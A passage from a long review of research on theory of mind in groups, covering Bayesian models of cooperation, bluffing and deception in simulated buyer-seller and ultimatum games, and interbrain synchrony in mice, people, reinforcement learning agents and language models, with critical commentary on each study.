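The third model does not know how many contributions the group needs, so beating it is only weak evidence for the average-member model. Guessing that everyone keeps their money when the threshold is two and contributes when it is four would be right about 61% of the time. The average-member model's lead over reinforcement learning is more informative, but it is only four percentage points on left-out games, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 8. That lead is more convincing because the average-member model has three adjustable numbers per person, while the reinforcement learning model has five. Participants also seem to have learned during the game, since a version of the model that never updated its belief was right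 only 66% of the time on the fitted games.

The model also estimates how likely each participant thought the group was to succeed, and these estimates matched the actual outcomes with 71% accuracy. Always predicting success when the threshold was two and failure when it was four would be right about 75% of the time. The two figures may not be comparable, though, if the researchers scored probabilities rather than yes-or-no predictions.

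People also form beliefs about groups they only watch. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied how many members of a group moved in straight lines. Observers thought the group was more likely to have a norm when more members did.

### Individual and group value in the brain

In *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups*, Park, Sestito and colleagues (2019) scanned participants during the same game. They describe Khalvati and colleagues' work as another way of modelling the same behavioural data, so their paper is not independent evidence for the average-member model. They analysed 25 people, excluding those who moved too much in the scanner or whose questionnaire answers suggested they might not have believed the other players were real.

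Their model also has a single belief about the average member, but updates it by prediction error. The value of contributing is

value = ω × individual value + (1 − ω) × group value

where ω sets the balance between the two. Individual value is what the player gains now by contributing instead of keeping her money. Group value is the reward she can still expect from the group's success in this round and later ones. The model fitted better with both parts than with either alone, and ω averaged 0.65.

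Group value gives less weight to later rounds, and the discount is steeper when the threshold is lower. At the start of a game, it includes the equivalent of 4.8 rounds of future reward if the group needs four contributions, but only 1.7 if it needs two. Both numbers fall to one by the last round. The larger fall at the higher threshold fits the faster decline in contributions there. However, group value is high whenever the group is likely to succeed, even if it would succeed without the player. In Khalvati and colleagues' model, a player contributes only if she expects to make a difference, so the two models explain the same choices differently.

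Park and colleagues found that adding beliefs about other people's beliefs did not improve their model. They suggest that participants may not have reasoned so deeply because they saw only totals. *A Bayesian Theory of Conformity in Collective Decision Making* (Khalvati, Mirbagheri and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to include deeper reasoning by starting from people's tendency to do what the group does.

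In the scans, activity in the vmPFC rose with the immediate advantage of keeping the money rather than contributing it. Activity in the lateral frontopolar cortex, on the outer side of the very front of the brain, rose with group value. Both signals appeared when participants saw the result of the previous round. Neither was significant when participants chose, after correction for the number of tests, perhaps because they had already decided.

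Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobes, rose with the believed probability that others would keep their money, and activity in the TPJ rose with the believed probability that they would contribute. Park and colleagues conclude that these regions update beliefs about the group and monitor different strategies. But the two probabilities add up to one, so the regions may be responding in opposite directions to the same quantity. The TPJ peaks are also within a centimetre of parietal areas where activity followed group value, which itself rises when the player expects more contributions. Park and colleagues report that they could separate the group-value signal from the belief, but the overlap makes the TPJ's role harder to determine. In the rock-paper-scissors study, TPJ activity followed how much a belief changed rather than the belief itself.

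### Who is on whose side?

Imagining an average member is useful if everyone in the group faces the same choice. If some members work together against others, an observer also needs to know who is on which team. Three people can divide into teams in five ways, counting everyone together and everyone alone. Five people can divide in 52 ways, and ten in 115,975.

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) uses inverse planning to infer who is working together from how they move. Three hunters play a stag hunt with two stags and two hares. A hare is worth one point and a stag is worth 20, shared between the hunters who catch it. The model plans for a team as if a single agent controlled all its members and wanted the highest total reward. It assumes that a hunter working alone plans his own best response to what he expects the others to do. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer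 how probable each possible set of teams is, given what the hunters do.

Suppose a hunter steps towards a stag, which he would do with probability 0.7 on a team and 0.2 alone. An observer who started with even odds now thinks it 78% likely that he is on a team. If he then turns towards a hare, which he would do with probability 0.1 on a team and 0.7 alone, the figure falls to 33%. In one of the scenes, a single change of direction like this reversed people's judgements as well as the model's.

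Thirty-seven people saw nine scenes and judged at three points in each which hunters were cooperating. Their average ratings correlated at 0.90 with the model's answers, though people were less confident than the model and, in one scene, quicker to see cooperation. People also predicted the hunters' next moves, and these predictions correlated at 0.74 with the model's. The correlation was only 0.38 for a version of the model that reasoned about what others would do but could not plan as a team.

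The results for team judgements would be more convincing with a comparison to a simple rule such as "hunters who approach each other are on the same team". Hunters have to converge on a stag to catch it, so this rule might have done well too. Shum and colleagues plan to test the model in scenes where teammates help each other from a distance, for instance by opening doors. They also acknowledge that their calculations scale poorly, and that large groups may require methods that don't model individual minds.

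### Cooperating with those who share one's motives

An agent that can tell who is cooperating can choose whom to cooperate with. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* introduces a simulated agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which cares about other players to the extent that it believes they are Reciprocators too:

utility = own payoff + Σ (other player's payoff × probability that this player is a Reciprocator)

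Suppose Bob can pay one unit to give Alice three. He initially believes she is a Reciprocator with probability 0.5, selfish with probability 0.25, and an unconditional altruist with probability 0.25. Giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to him, so he gives. If Alice had moved first and kept her money, he would lower the probability that she is a Reciprocator to about 2%, given the low rate of accidental actions in most of the simulations, and would keep his own money. But if he had already refused to give to her, he would learn much less from her refusal, because a Reciprocator who thought he was selfish would also refuse. Bob therefore needs to consider what Alice believes about him.

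In the simulations, these agents evolved in populations of ten, where more successful types tended to spread. The costs, benefits and options changed with every interaction. Selfish agents did best when each pair met only once or twice, but Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three times or more. When pairs met nine times, Reciprocators remained more common than selfish agents until about 30% of actions were accidental. Reciprocators could also do well when no pair met twice, if enough interactions were public. Mistakes about what others had done harmed them more than accidental actions did, and selfish agents won once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions.

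Reciprocators also beat most fixed strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting always earns a player a higher reward in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation among the fixed strategies collapsed when more than 10% of actions were accidental, while Reciprocators kept cooperating at two to three times that rate. A Reciprocator that knows its partner well can dismiss one defection as a probable accident, whereas tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, always retaliates.

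These results show that inferring motives can help cooperation evolve, but not that human cooperation evolved this way. Unlike people, the simulated agents have the advantage of starting with a complete list of the types they might meet.

### When members have different roles

Reciprocators keep a separate belief about each player, so they need to see who did what. A player who only has a belief about the average member cannot reward contributors or avoid free-riders, and she can also misjudge what the group will do.

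Suppose a group needs two contributions. Two of the other four members always contribute and the other two never do, so the player can safely keep her money. If she starts with a flat prior and counts only the others' choices, after ten rounds her belief is Beta(21, 21), with a mean of 0.5. She thinks there is a 0.25 chance that exactly one of the four will contribute next time and a 0.68 chance that at least two will. The true probabilities are 0 and 1. More rounds would hardly help, because her model treats every choice as a toss of the same coin. She could have noticed the problem from the totals alone, since four people tossing fair coins would get exactly two heads ten times in a row about once in 18,000 attempts.

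She also cannot predict from the average what will happen if somebody leaves. If a regular contributor leaves, the group is one short and depends on her, whereas losing a free-rider changes nothing. Likewise, when someone goes missing from a rescue team, it matters whether that person is the medic.

Roles can make a group much more reliable without raising the average rate of volunteering. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of games for testing agents built on language models, includes a volunteer's dilemma in which a group of five needs only one volunteer. If each agent independently volunteers a fifth of the time, about a third of rounds have no volunteer. If one agent always volunteers and the others never do, the average rate is the same, but every round has a volunteer. The benchmark measures role specialization separately from how often agents volunteer.

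When players can be identified, Khalvati and colleagues suggest extending their model to a joint belief about all of them, although this brings back much of the computation that modelling an average member avoids. They also suggest that people might treat members who behave alike as a subgroup. With ten degrees of willingness, a player would consider 100 combinations for two subgroups instead of 10,000 for four individuals, but would first have to work out who belongs to which subgroup.

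Jha and colleagues still model each person separately, but in a simpler way. A language model writes short programs that could explain what someone has been doing, such as "patrol the border", and the method weighs these programs using Bayes' rule. This could suit a team whose members stick to their roles, since a program can describe a routine without representing the person's beliefs or desires. The method predicted people's actions about as well as other people did, but each person in that test acted alone.

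## Hiding one's preferences from an observer: the buyer and seller game

People who know that someone is drawing conclusions from their behaviour may change it to influence those conclusions. A house buyer who loves a property may feign indifference to get a better price. A buyer who misleads through his own choices has to give something up, at least for a while, whereas the advisers in Diaconescu and colleagues' card game could mislead without any sacrifice, by holding up the wrong colour. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer and a seller, each maximising only its own reward, to find out when the buyer's sacrifice is worthwhile.

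The buyer enters a T-shaped maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. He walks to one fruit and eats it. His reward is how much he values that fruit minus the number of steps he took. The seller sees the distances and his choice, but not his preferences. She then sets a price for each fruit, and he buys one. His reward from the purchase is the fruit's value to him minus its price, and hers is the price. The buyer's values for the two fruits always add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. Each pair plays only once.

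Alon and colleagues model the game as an interactive POMDP, whose hidden state includes a model of the other agent, meaning its preferences, its beliefs and how it chooses. An agent updates its beliefs about that model by Bayes' rule. To calculate how likely an action is under a given model, it must solve the other agent's decision problem, including any model the other agent has of it. As in Yoshida and colleagues' stag hunt, a cap on recursion depth keeps this from continuing forever, and each agent assumes that the other reasons exactly one level less deeply. Even so, with ten possible models, an agent at level 3 has to solve about 1,000 POMDPs.

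### Up the levels

The levels start at −1. A level −1 buyer ignores the seller and treats each stage as the whole game, choosing by the softmax rule. A level 0 seller assumes she faces such a buyer and infers his preferences by inverse reinforcement learning. If he walks eight steps for an apple, it is probably worth at least 8 to him, so she prices it just below 8.

In a smaller example, the apple is three steps away and the orange seven. The seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to be an apple lover, who values apples at 8 and oranges at 2, or an orange lover, who values them the other way round. After subtracting 1 for each step, the apple is worth 5 to the apple lover and the orange −5. To the orange lover, they are worth −1 and 1. With β = 1, the apple lover almost always picks the apple, while the orange lover picks it with probability 0.12. If the buyer picks the apple, the probability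 that he is an apple lover therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.89. Suppose the seller then charges 7 for an apple and 3 for an orange, and would have reversed these prices if the buyer had picked the orange.

A level 1 buyer foresees these prices. An orange lover who walks to the orange gains 1, then pays 7 for an orange worth 8 to him, for a total of 2. If he bluffs by walking to the apple, he loses 1 but later pays only 3 for an orange, for a total of 4. The apple lover has no reason to bluff, because walking to the orange would cost him 10 and save him only 4. Applying the softmax rule to these totals gives the second row of the table.

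| Buyer | Apple lover picks apple | Orange lover picks apple | Probability of apple lover after apple | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level −1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Level 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

Picking the apple is strong evidence about a level −1 buyer's preferences and almost no evidence about a level 1 buyer's.

The last column is one of three measures that Alon and colleagues take from information theory. Mutual information is how much the buyer's choice reveals about his preferences:

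I = Σ P(preference) × P(choice | preference) × log(P(choice | preference) / P(choice))

This measure is zero if every kind of buyer chooses alike, and its maximum in this example is 0.69. The researchers measure how much the seller trusts the buyer's choice by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her beliefs before and after she sees it. When the buyer picks the apple, this divergence is 0.35 for a seller who expects a level −1 buyer and 0.002 for one who expects a level 1 buyer. The researchers also measure how badly the seller has misjudged the buyer, using the divergence between his actual choice probabilities and the ones she expects. When a level 0 seller meets a level 1 buyer, this second divergence is 1.52 if he prefers oranges and 0.01 if he prefers apples.

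In the simulations, level 1 buyers took an apple within two steps whether they liked apples or not. When both fruits were five steps away, a buyer who valued apples at 6 picked one only about half the time, while a level 0 seller expected him to pick one almost every time. Other researchers had made agents hide their intentions by rewarding them for low mutual information. Alon and colleagues' buyers had no such reward and bluffed only because it got them cheaper fruit.

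A level 2 seller expects the bluff. In the example, after the buyer picks the apple, she still thinks the buyer is almost equally likely to prefer either fruit, so she might charge 5 for each. Compared with a level 0 seller, she earns 2 more from each bluffing orange lover and 2 less from each apple lover. The bluff now brings the orange lover a total of 2, the same as choosing honestly.

In the simulations, level 2 sellers disregarded a buyer's choice of an apple one step away, but took the choice of an apple further away than the orange as strong evidence of his preference, because a buyer was unlikely to walk that far for a fruit he didn't like.

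A level 3 buyer foresees the prices a sceptical seller will set but can do little about them. He behaves much like a level 1 buyer, because the seller would otherwise charge him heavily for his favourite fruit. He finds new bluffs mainly when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues take this as a hint that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in similar games. But this buyer has only one choice to disguise, and in a longer game he could build up a false reputation, which might make another level of reasoning more useful.

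### What suspicion costs

Inverse reinforcement learning works well when the observed agent doesn't care what the observer concludes. It can work even better when the agent is cooperative, because it then has a reason to make its preferences obvious. It fails when the agent gains by misleading the observer. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind leads to deception only when the two agents' interests conflict.

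A better model of the buyer corrects the seller's overconfidence, lowering her estimate from 0.89 to 0.53. But she still can't tell which fruit he likes, because both kinds of buyer now make the same choice.

Scepticism also costs the seller money when the buyer is honest. If a level −1 buyer picks the apple, the seller would earn 6.6 on average by charging 7 for apples and 3 for oranges. A level 2 seller ignores this informative choice, charges 5 for each, and earns only 5.

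*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates a more serious case of misplaced suspicion in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money. The receiver can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Some of the simplest senders make random offers whatever the receiver does. Others start near zero and offer more after a rejection and less after an acceptance, up to a limit. A level 0 receiver can usually tell the two apart from the first offer. She rejects a responsive sender's low offers until they improve, but accepts what a random sender offers because rejection would not change his later offers.

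A level 1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. He opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, then offers as little as he can. The receiver cannot detect the pretence using Bayes' rule, because a random sender is as likely to produce this sequence of offers as any other.

A level 2 receiver knows this trick, but she needs five rounds on average to recognise a sender who really is random, compared with two for a level 0 receiver. She does even worse against a responsive sender. His very low opening offer doesn't fit the bluffer she expects, so she concludes that he is random and accepts one poor offer after another. Rejecting a single offer would show her that he responds, but she sees no point in trying. The researchers propose that a similar process may help to explain paranoia, in which case the receiver's losses would come from resignation rather than from retaliating against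 imagined enemies.

She falls into this trap because she assumes every strategic sender is at level 1. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a receiver who considered several levels might avoid it. People can probably consider several levels, since most players in Buergi and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors study adapted to opponents at three different levels.

### Detecting an opponent one cannot model

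A level 0 receiver cannot represent a level 1 sender, but she can notice when the sender's behavior doesn't match any sender she can imagine. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) adds an alarm to the interactive POMDP that detects this mismatch. For each kind of sender she can imagine, the receiver simulates many possible games and compares them with the real one in two ways. She compresses the sequence of offers with the file compression program gzip and checks whether it shrinks about as much as the simulated sequences do. A supposedly random sender who keeps repeating the same low offer fails this test, because repeated offers compress more than random ones. She also checks whether her total winnings are in the expected range. If no kind of sender passes both tests, she rejects every offer for the rest of the game.

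This costs her money too, so the alarm is useful mainly as a threat. A level 1 sender can simulate the receiver, including her alarm, so he has a reason to avoid setting it off. In the simulations, he still pretended to be random, but varied his offers more and made some of them more generous. In one version, the ratio of his winnings to hers fell by more than 40%.

A smaller gap does not necessarily make the receiver richer, and no single alarm setting worked best against every sender. Against the less greedy of the two deceivers, some settings left her with less than half of what she would have earned without the alarm. Strict settings also produced false alarms against truly random senders, who can't be deterred, and these left her with very little. The version with the 40% reduction accepts total winnings only between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A random sender's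 first offer falls outside that range more than half the time, and the receiver never reconsiders a kind of sender she has ruled out.

Alon and colleagues also tested the alarm in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. A level 2 player could see through a level 1 player's bluff and take two points from him in every round. With the alarm, the level 1 player noticed that his opponent was behaving oddly and switched to the option whose worst possible outcome was least bad. That option was to play honestly, and both players then scored zero.

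### Do people bluff and doubt like this?

Alon and colleagues leave open how closely people's behavior would match their simulations. *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management* describes a similar game, which 76 people played for 60 rounds during brain scans. The buyer learns what an object is worth to him, from 1 to 10, and suggests a price. The seller then sets the actual price, and they trade if that price is below the object's value. The buyer gives up nothing by suggesting a price, unlike when he walks through the maze, so the seller has less reason to believe the suggestion. For example, a buyer can suggest 2 just as easily whether he values the object at 10 or at 3.

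*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* provides clearer evidence that people accept a short-term loss to mislead others. Senders sent a series of true or false messages, and receivers decided how far to rely on each. One period counted for much more than the others. About 28% of senders told the truth until that period and then lied, and receivers trusted them too much at that point. Telling receivers what the senders wanted made little difference in the first two games, although players learned something with more practice. These receivers were less sceptical than a level 2 seller, at least to begin with.

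Successful deception doesn't show that the deceiver is thinking about the other person's beliefs. *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* gives the example of a game in which a player can trap an opponent by moving away from a treasure. He may expect the opponent to take his move as a clue, or he may have noticed that opponents tend to follow him. In the buyer and seller game, researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing the distances. A buyer who understands how the seller draws conclusions should adjust his bluff immediately, while one who has only learned a trick would need more practice. Researchers can also test whether understanding other people's minds leads to deception by teaching children about them, and Alon and colleagues cite a study in which such lessons led children to deceive.

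The time people take to decide can also reveal preferences that their choices hide. In *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) found that bargainers on eBay took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. A long delay before a rejection therefore suggests that the offer was tempting. The simulated buyers reveal nothing this way, because the seller sees only which fruit they pick.

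Nobody has yet shown that reasoning too deeply makes people paranoid. Alon and colleagues suggest testing this by having people play the ultimatum game against computer senders at different levels. They predict that people prone to paranoia will do as well as others against deceptive senders but will overestimate simple ones.

### When to model an opponent's mind

If modelling an opponent is expensive and sometimes harmful, an agent needs a way to decide when to do it. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that it should start when

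λ₁ × IA + λ₂ × (1 − AT) + λ₃ × |RS − 1| > θ

IA, information asymmetry, is how much the two sides' information differs. AT, accessible tractability, is how well the agent can find a solution by analysis alone. RS, relative sophistication, is the agent's own sophistication divided by its estimate of the opponent's. The λs are weights and θ is a threshold. The agent then decides whether to trust the resulting picture of the opponent. It should do so more readily when the signals are strong and less readily when the conflict is complex. It reasons one step deeper only while the expected gain outweighs the downside.

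The rule sensibly implies that the fruit seller should model the buyer. Only he knows his preferences, and she can't calculate a good price without some assumption about how he chooses.

In other cases, the formula conflicts with Gurney's account. Gurney treats information asymmetry as necessary, since without it there is nothing to infer. But if the weights and threshold are all 1, an agent with IA = 0, AT = 0.2 and RS = 2 scores 1.8 and starts modelling its opponent. Multiplying the other terms by IA would prevent this. Gurney keeps the additive version because it is more flexible, and leaves the choice between them to later simulations and experiments. The model is so far purely theoretical, with no values for its weights or thresholds.

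The RS term also does little to help someone facing a skilled deceiver. If she mistakes him for her equal, RS is 1 and the term is zero, however wrong she is. In Gurney's model, an agent first assumes that its opponent is about as sophisticated as itself, then revises this estimate in response to signals. An alarm like the one in the ultimatum game could be such a signal, but its false alarms would also make her overestimate honest opponents. The model covers only a single encounter, so it does not describe how attacker and defender learn about each other over time.

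## Recording both partners at once: mice, people and artificial agents

In many of the brain studies so far, the other player was an algorithm, so researchers could record only one brain. When both players are alive, researchers can record them together and look for activity that rises and falls in both brains at once, which they call interbrain synchrony. This may happen simply because both partners are seeing or hearing the same thing, as Scientific American's *Brain Waves Synchronize when People Interact* mentions, so synchrony doesn't by itself show that they are modelling each other.

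Suppose the activity in each brain is the sum of a response to some event that both partners witness and some noise of its own. The correlation between the brains is then

r = variance of the response / (variance of the response + variance of the noise)

If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5, although neither brain contains any information about the other. Two people who make the same movements at the same time will also show similar activity.

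In *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment*, researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 24 pairs who sorted shapes by rules they had agreed on. From 45 to 180 milliseconds after a shape appeared, everyone in the study showed similar activity, which Neuroscience News' *Brains Sync Up When People Collaborate* attributes to their looking at the same pattern. Only collaborating pairs later developed a lasting similarity, which grew as they got better at the task, so the shape alone cannot explain it. But two people applying the same rule to the same shape might process it similarly without thinking about each other.

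A common check is to compare real pairs with random pairs of people who did not work together. The review *What binds us?* describes pilots and co-pilots in a flight simulator whose brain activity was strongly linked during takeoff and landing, when they had to cooperate, but not while cruising. Random pairs showed no significant link. This comparison rules out explanations based on what every takeoff has in common, but not those based on events that only one crew experienced, such as a remark that both pilots heard at the same moment.

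### The part two mice share

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, recorded individual neurons in the dmPFC of pairs of mice that were free to sniff, chase, fight or ignore each other. The neurons carried a protein that glows when a cell is active, and a miniature microscope on each mouse's head filmed the glow. In 13 pairs the researchers recorded glutamatergic neurons, which excite other cells and make up most of the cortex. In another 14 they recorded GABAergic neurons, which inhibit other cells.

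Earlier studies of synchrony mostly averaged over all the neurons in a region, which can hide correlations between individual neurons. Suppose each mouse has two equally variable neurons, and the only correlation is 0.6, between one neuron in the first mouse and one in the second. The two averages then have a correlation of only 0.3. With 100 neurons per mouse and still only one correlated pair, it would be 0.006.

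Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for the combinations of neurons that vary together most strongly. If X and Y are the recordings from the two mice, the method finds weights w and v, of fixed overall size, that maximise

covariance(Xw, Yv)

In the example, all the weight would go to the two matching neurons. The method then finds the next-best combination at right angles to the first, and so on. Even pure noise has a best combination, so the researchers kept only those whose correlation was higher than in data scrambled in time. These combinations make up the "shared subspace". The remaining activity in each mouse makes up its "unique subspace".

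The shared part accounted for about 30% of the variation in GABAergic activity but only about 5% of the variation in glutamatergic activity. This was surprising because GABAergic neurons are a minority in the dmPFC. During social behaviour, 45% of GABAergic neurons changed their activity, compared with 10% of glutamatergic neurons. Removing the socially responsive GABAergic neurons from the data lowered the correlation between the brains, while removing the corresponding glutamatergic neurons did not significantly reduce it.

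Pairs of mice that fought more shared more of their GABAergic activity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fighting animals simply attend more closely to each other. *What binds us?* reports that links between human brains appear during cooperation but not competition. The mouse result, however, is a reason not to treat synchrony as a measure of goodwill.

### Same room, same events, same movements

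The researchers tested several simpler explanations for the correlation. Two slowly changing signals can correlate by chance, so they checked that the correlation remained after removing each signal's own rhythm. They also put a divider between the mice and found no significant shared combinations. Mice from different pairs, which had never interacted during the recordings, showed no more correlation than chance. Being in the same room or going through the same kind of session is therefore not enough to produce the correlation. However, the divider also prevented fights, which both mice experience at once.

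To account for movement, Zhang and colleagues tracked both animals' poses and actions and extracted 75 features of their behaviour. Movements correlated between the two mice made up only 9% of the variation in behaviour, and still only 20% during aggression. In GABAergic neurons, the combined behaviour of both mice explained about 28% of the shared activity. A fifth of that explained portion came from partner behaviour that was not correlated with the mouse's own.

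Zhang and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that dmPFC neurons can represent what another animal is doing, and the result is hard to explain by matching movements. But a fifth of 28% is only about 6% of the shared activity, and nearly three quarters of that activity isn't explained by anything the researchers measured. Some of it may reflect smells, sounds, or arousal that both mice felt after a fight. Representing what a partner does also falls far short of theory of mind, because a neuron that responds whenever another mouse approaches may carry no information about what that mouse wants or will do next.

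### Taking the shared part out of an artificial agent

Removing a particular combination of activity is very difficult in a living brain but easy in an artificial network. Zhang and colleagues trained two agents in a simple world of tiles. The explorer earned rewards for visiting new tiles. The chaser earned rewards for colliding with the explorer, keeping it in view and doing some exploring of its own. Each agent could see only part of the world and had its own recurrent network of 256 units, which carried information from one step to the next. The agents learned by trial and error over 80 million steps.

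As the chaser learned to follow the explorer, shared activity appeared between their two networks. In a control version without the social rewards, the agents mostly ignored each other and their networks shared much less activity. The control networks shared almost none even when the researchers gave the agents the same view as the social agents, or a view of the whole arena, so receiving the same kind of input is not enough to produce the effect. Identical actions did not explain it either. The researchers also found shared activity in three other environments with different mixtures of cooperation and competition.

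Still, agents that chase each other create shared events that indifferent agents do not. When the chaser closes in, both networks receive input about the same encounter. Giving indifferent agents the same field of view does not reproduce these events.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest shared combinations from the chaser's activity before the network chose its next move. If h is the activity of the 256 units and the columns of W are the ten combinations, the remaining activity is

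h′ = h − WWᵀh

The second term is the part of the activity that lies along those ten combinations. When this part was removed, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of random activity did not significantly change these measures.

This shows that the chaser needs the activity it shares with the explorer, but not that it needs synchrony itself. The chaser's network has no access to the explorer's, and the researchers changed only the chaser. It probably failed because the deleted activity represented where the explorer was. A robot that loses track of a rolling ball also stops chasing it, even though the ball has no network to synchronise with. The random control does not rule out this explanation, because random activity may have little effect on any decision. A fairer comparison would remove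 unshared activity that affects the chaser's moves just as much, such as the activity it uses to find new tiles.

Chasers that represented the explorer's behaviour more strongly collided with it more, and the more aggressive mouse in a pair also represented its partner more strongly. *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, a related study, found information about the partner in both mice and artificial agents. Disrupting the artificial neurons that encoded the decisions to "hold" or "proceed" made the agents cooperate less well. That test has the advantage of targeting units with a known role in the task.

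### When language models talk to each other

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, looked for something similar in conversations between language models. Their six small models, from the Llama and Mistral families, played characters with private goals, such as a seller and a buyer haggling over a television. Each time a model was about to speak, the researchers recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers in each layer from which it generates its next words. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts one model's state from the other's previous one:

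predicted state of B = M × state of A + c

where M and c are fitted on some conversations and tested on others. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average state. The overall measure takes the best-predicted layer of B for every layer of A, counts negative scores as zero, averages the results, and does the same in the other direction.

The measure fell when researchers replaced one of the speakers with a passive model that read the same background and conversation but had no instruction to reply. This seems to rule out common input as the explanation. The measure also collapsed when they paired each state with one from a later turn, which rules out a fixed resemblance between two models, or between two characters in the same scene.

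However, the control doesn't rule out a more direct link between the two models, through the message itself. A seller about to name a price probably has some trace of that price in its hidden state, and once the buyer reads the price, the buyer's state reflects it too. A passive reader is not preparing a message, so its state should predict the buyer's less well even if neither model infers what the other is thinking. Showing the buyer a different message from the one the seller wrote would test this. If the seller's state predicts the buyer's only through the message, its advantage over the passive reader should largely disappear.

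Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report that more synchronised pairs performed better socially, as judged by another language model. Newer models tend to be better at most tasks, so the researchers controlled for instruction following and reasoning over long texts.

| Models in the pair | Pairs | Correlation | Controlling for instruction following | Controlling for long-text reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
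| Both Mistral | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Both Llama | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The paper describes the correlations as still significant after these controls, but a correlation of 0.27 across six pairs is far from significant. The pairs are also not independent, because each family contributes only three models. For the Llama models, most of the link between synchrony and social skill may reflect how well the models follow instructions.

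Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also ran a test more closely related to theory of mind. They found that a model's hidden state carried information about its partner's earlier emotions, which the model could not observe directly, and about what the partner was likely to feel and do next. They call this initial evidence and acknowledge that they have not tested whether synchrony causes better social performance.

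### Electrodes inside two human heads

Recordings from inside the skull track brain activity with far finer timing than fMRI. But doctors place the electrodes for medical reasons, so researchers have little say in which regions they record from. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) used such recordings to study both members of cooperating pairs at once in *Simultaneous intracranial recordings of interacting brains reveal neurocognitive dynamics of human cooperation*.

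Researchers have since recorded amygdala activity in both players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to mindbodygreen's *This Is What Happens In Your Brain When You're In Sync With Someone*. The 58 people recorded were under monitoring for epilepsy. The amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is involved in emotion and in processing social information. When both players cooperated, their patterns of amygdala activity became more alike. The patterns also changed in stages, which suggests that players first judged what the other was likely to do and then coordinated their response.

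When both players cooperate, however, they make the same choice, see the same result and receive the same reward. Comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection would control for the matching choices, but not for the reward, which is smaller when both defect. mindbodygreen reports that the similarity was more than two brains responding to the same situation, because it reflected earlier rounds and expectations about the other player. But both players also went through the same earlier rounds. After ten rounds of cooperation, both may expect an eleventh, and their brains may be similar for that reason. A good control would match each player with a stranger from another pair who had seen the same sequence of results and made the same choice. If real partners' brains were still more alike, their shared history could not fully explain the similarity.

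### Neurons that predict the opponent

A more direct approach is to look for neural activity that predicts what the other player will do next. Haroush and Williams (2015), in *Neuronal Prediction of Opponent's Behavior during Cooperative Social Interchange in Primates*, recorded neurons in pairs of monkeys playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the activity of some neurons predicted whether the opponent would cooperate or defect before the monkey could know the choice. Other neurons encoded the monkey's own choice, based on earlier results.

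These neurons cannot have been responding to the sight of the opponent's choice, because it was still hidden. A neuron that encodes only the monkey's own choice cannot explain the signal either. The previous round's result is harder to rule out as an explanation, because both monkeys had seen it and it may have influenced the opponent's next choice. For example, if the opponent cooperates 80% of the time after mutual cooperation and 30% of the time otherwise, a neuron that only registers mutual cooperation would predict the next choice fairly well.

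Haroush and Williams found that the neurons, taken together, predicted the opponent's choices almost as well as the monkeys' past behaviour allowed. This does not show how the monkeys made the prediction, because a player can learn an opponent's habits without considering what the opponent believes, as in the inspection game.

The researchers also disrupted the region with electrical stimulation. *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications* notes that the monkeys then cooperated with each other less often. Their choices did not change when no mutually beneficial outcome was possible, so the stimulation did not simply confuse them. They may have cooperated less because they could no longer predict their opponent, but this is uncertain because the stimulation probably also affected the neurons for their own choices.

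*Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* describes similar signals in the monkey amygdala. Of 205 neurons, 31 had activity related to the partner's choice after the researchers accounted for the value of the options and other factors. Chance would produce about ten at the threshold they used. Without the control for value, a neuron that tracks the better object would appear to predict the partner's choice, because two monkeys that both know which object is better tend to want the same one. One of the 31 neurons signalled which object the partner would choose well before the partner moved, but did not signal the recorded monkey's own choices.

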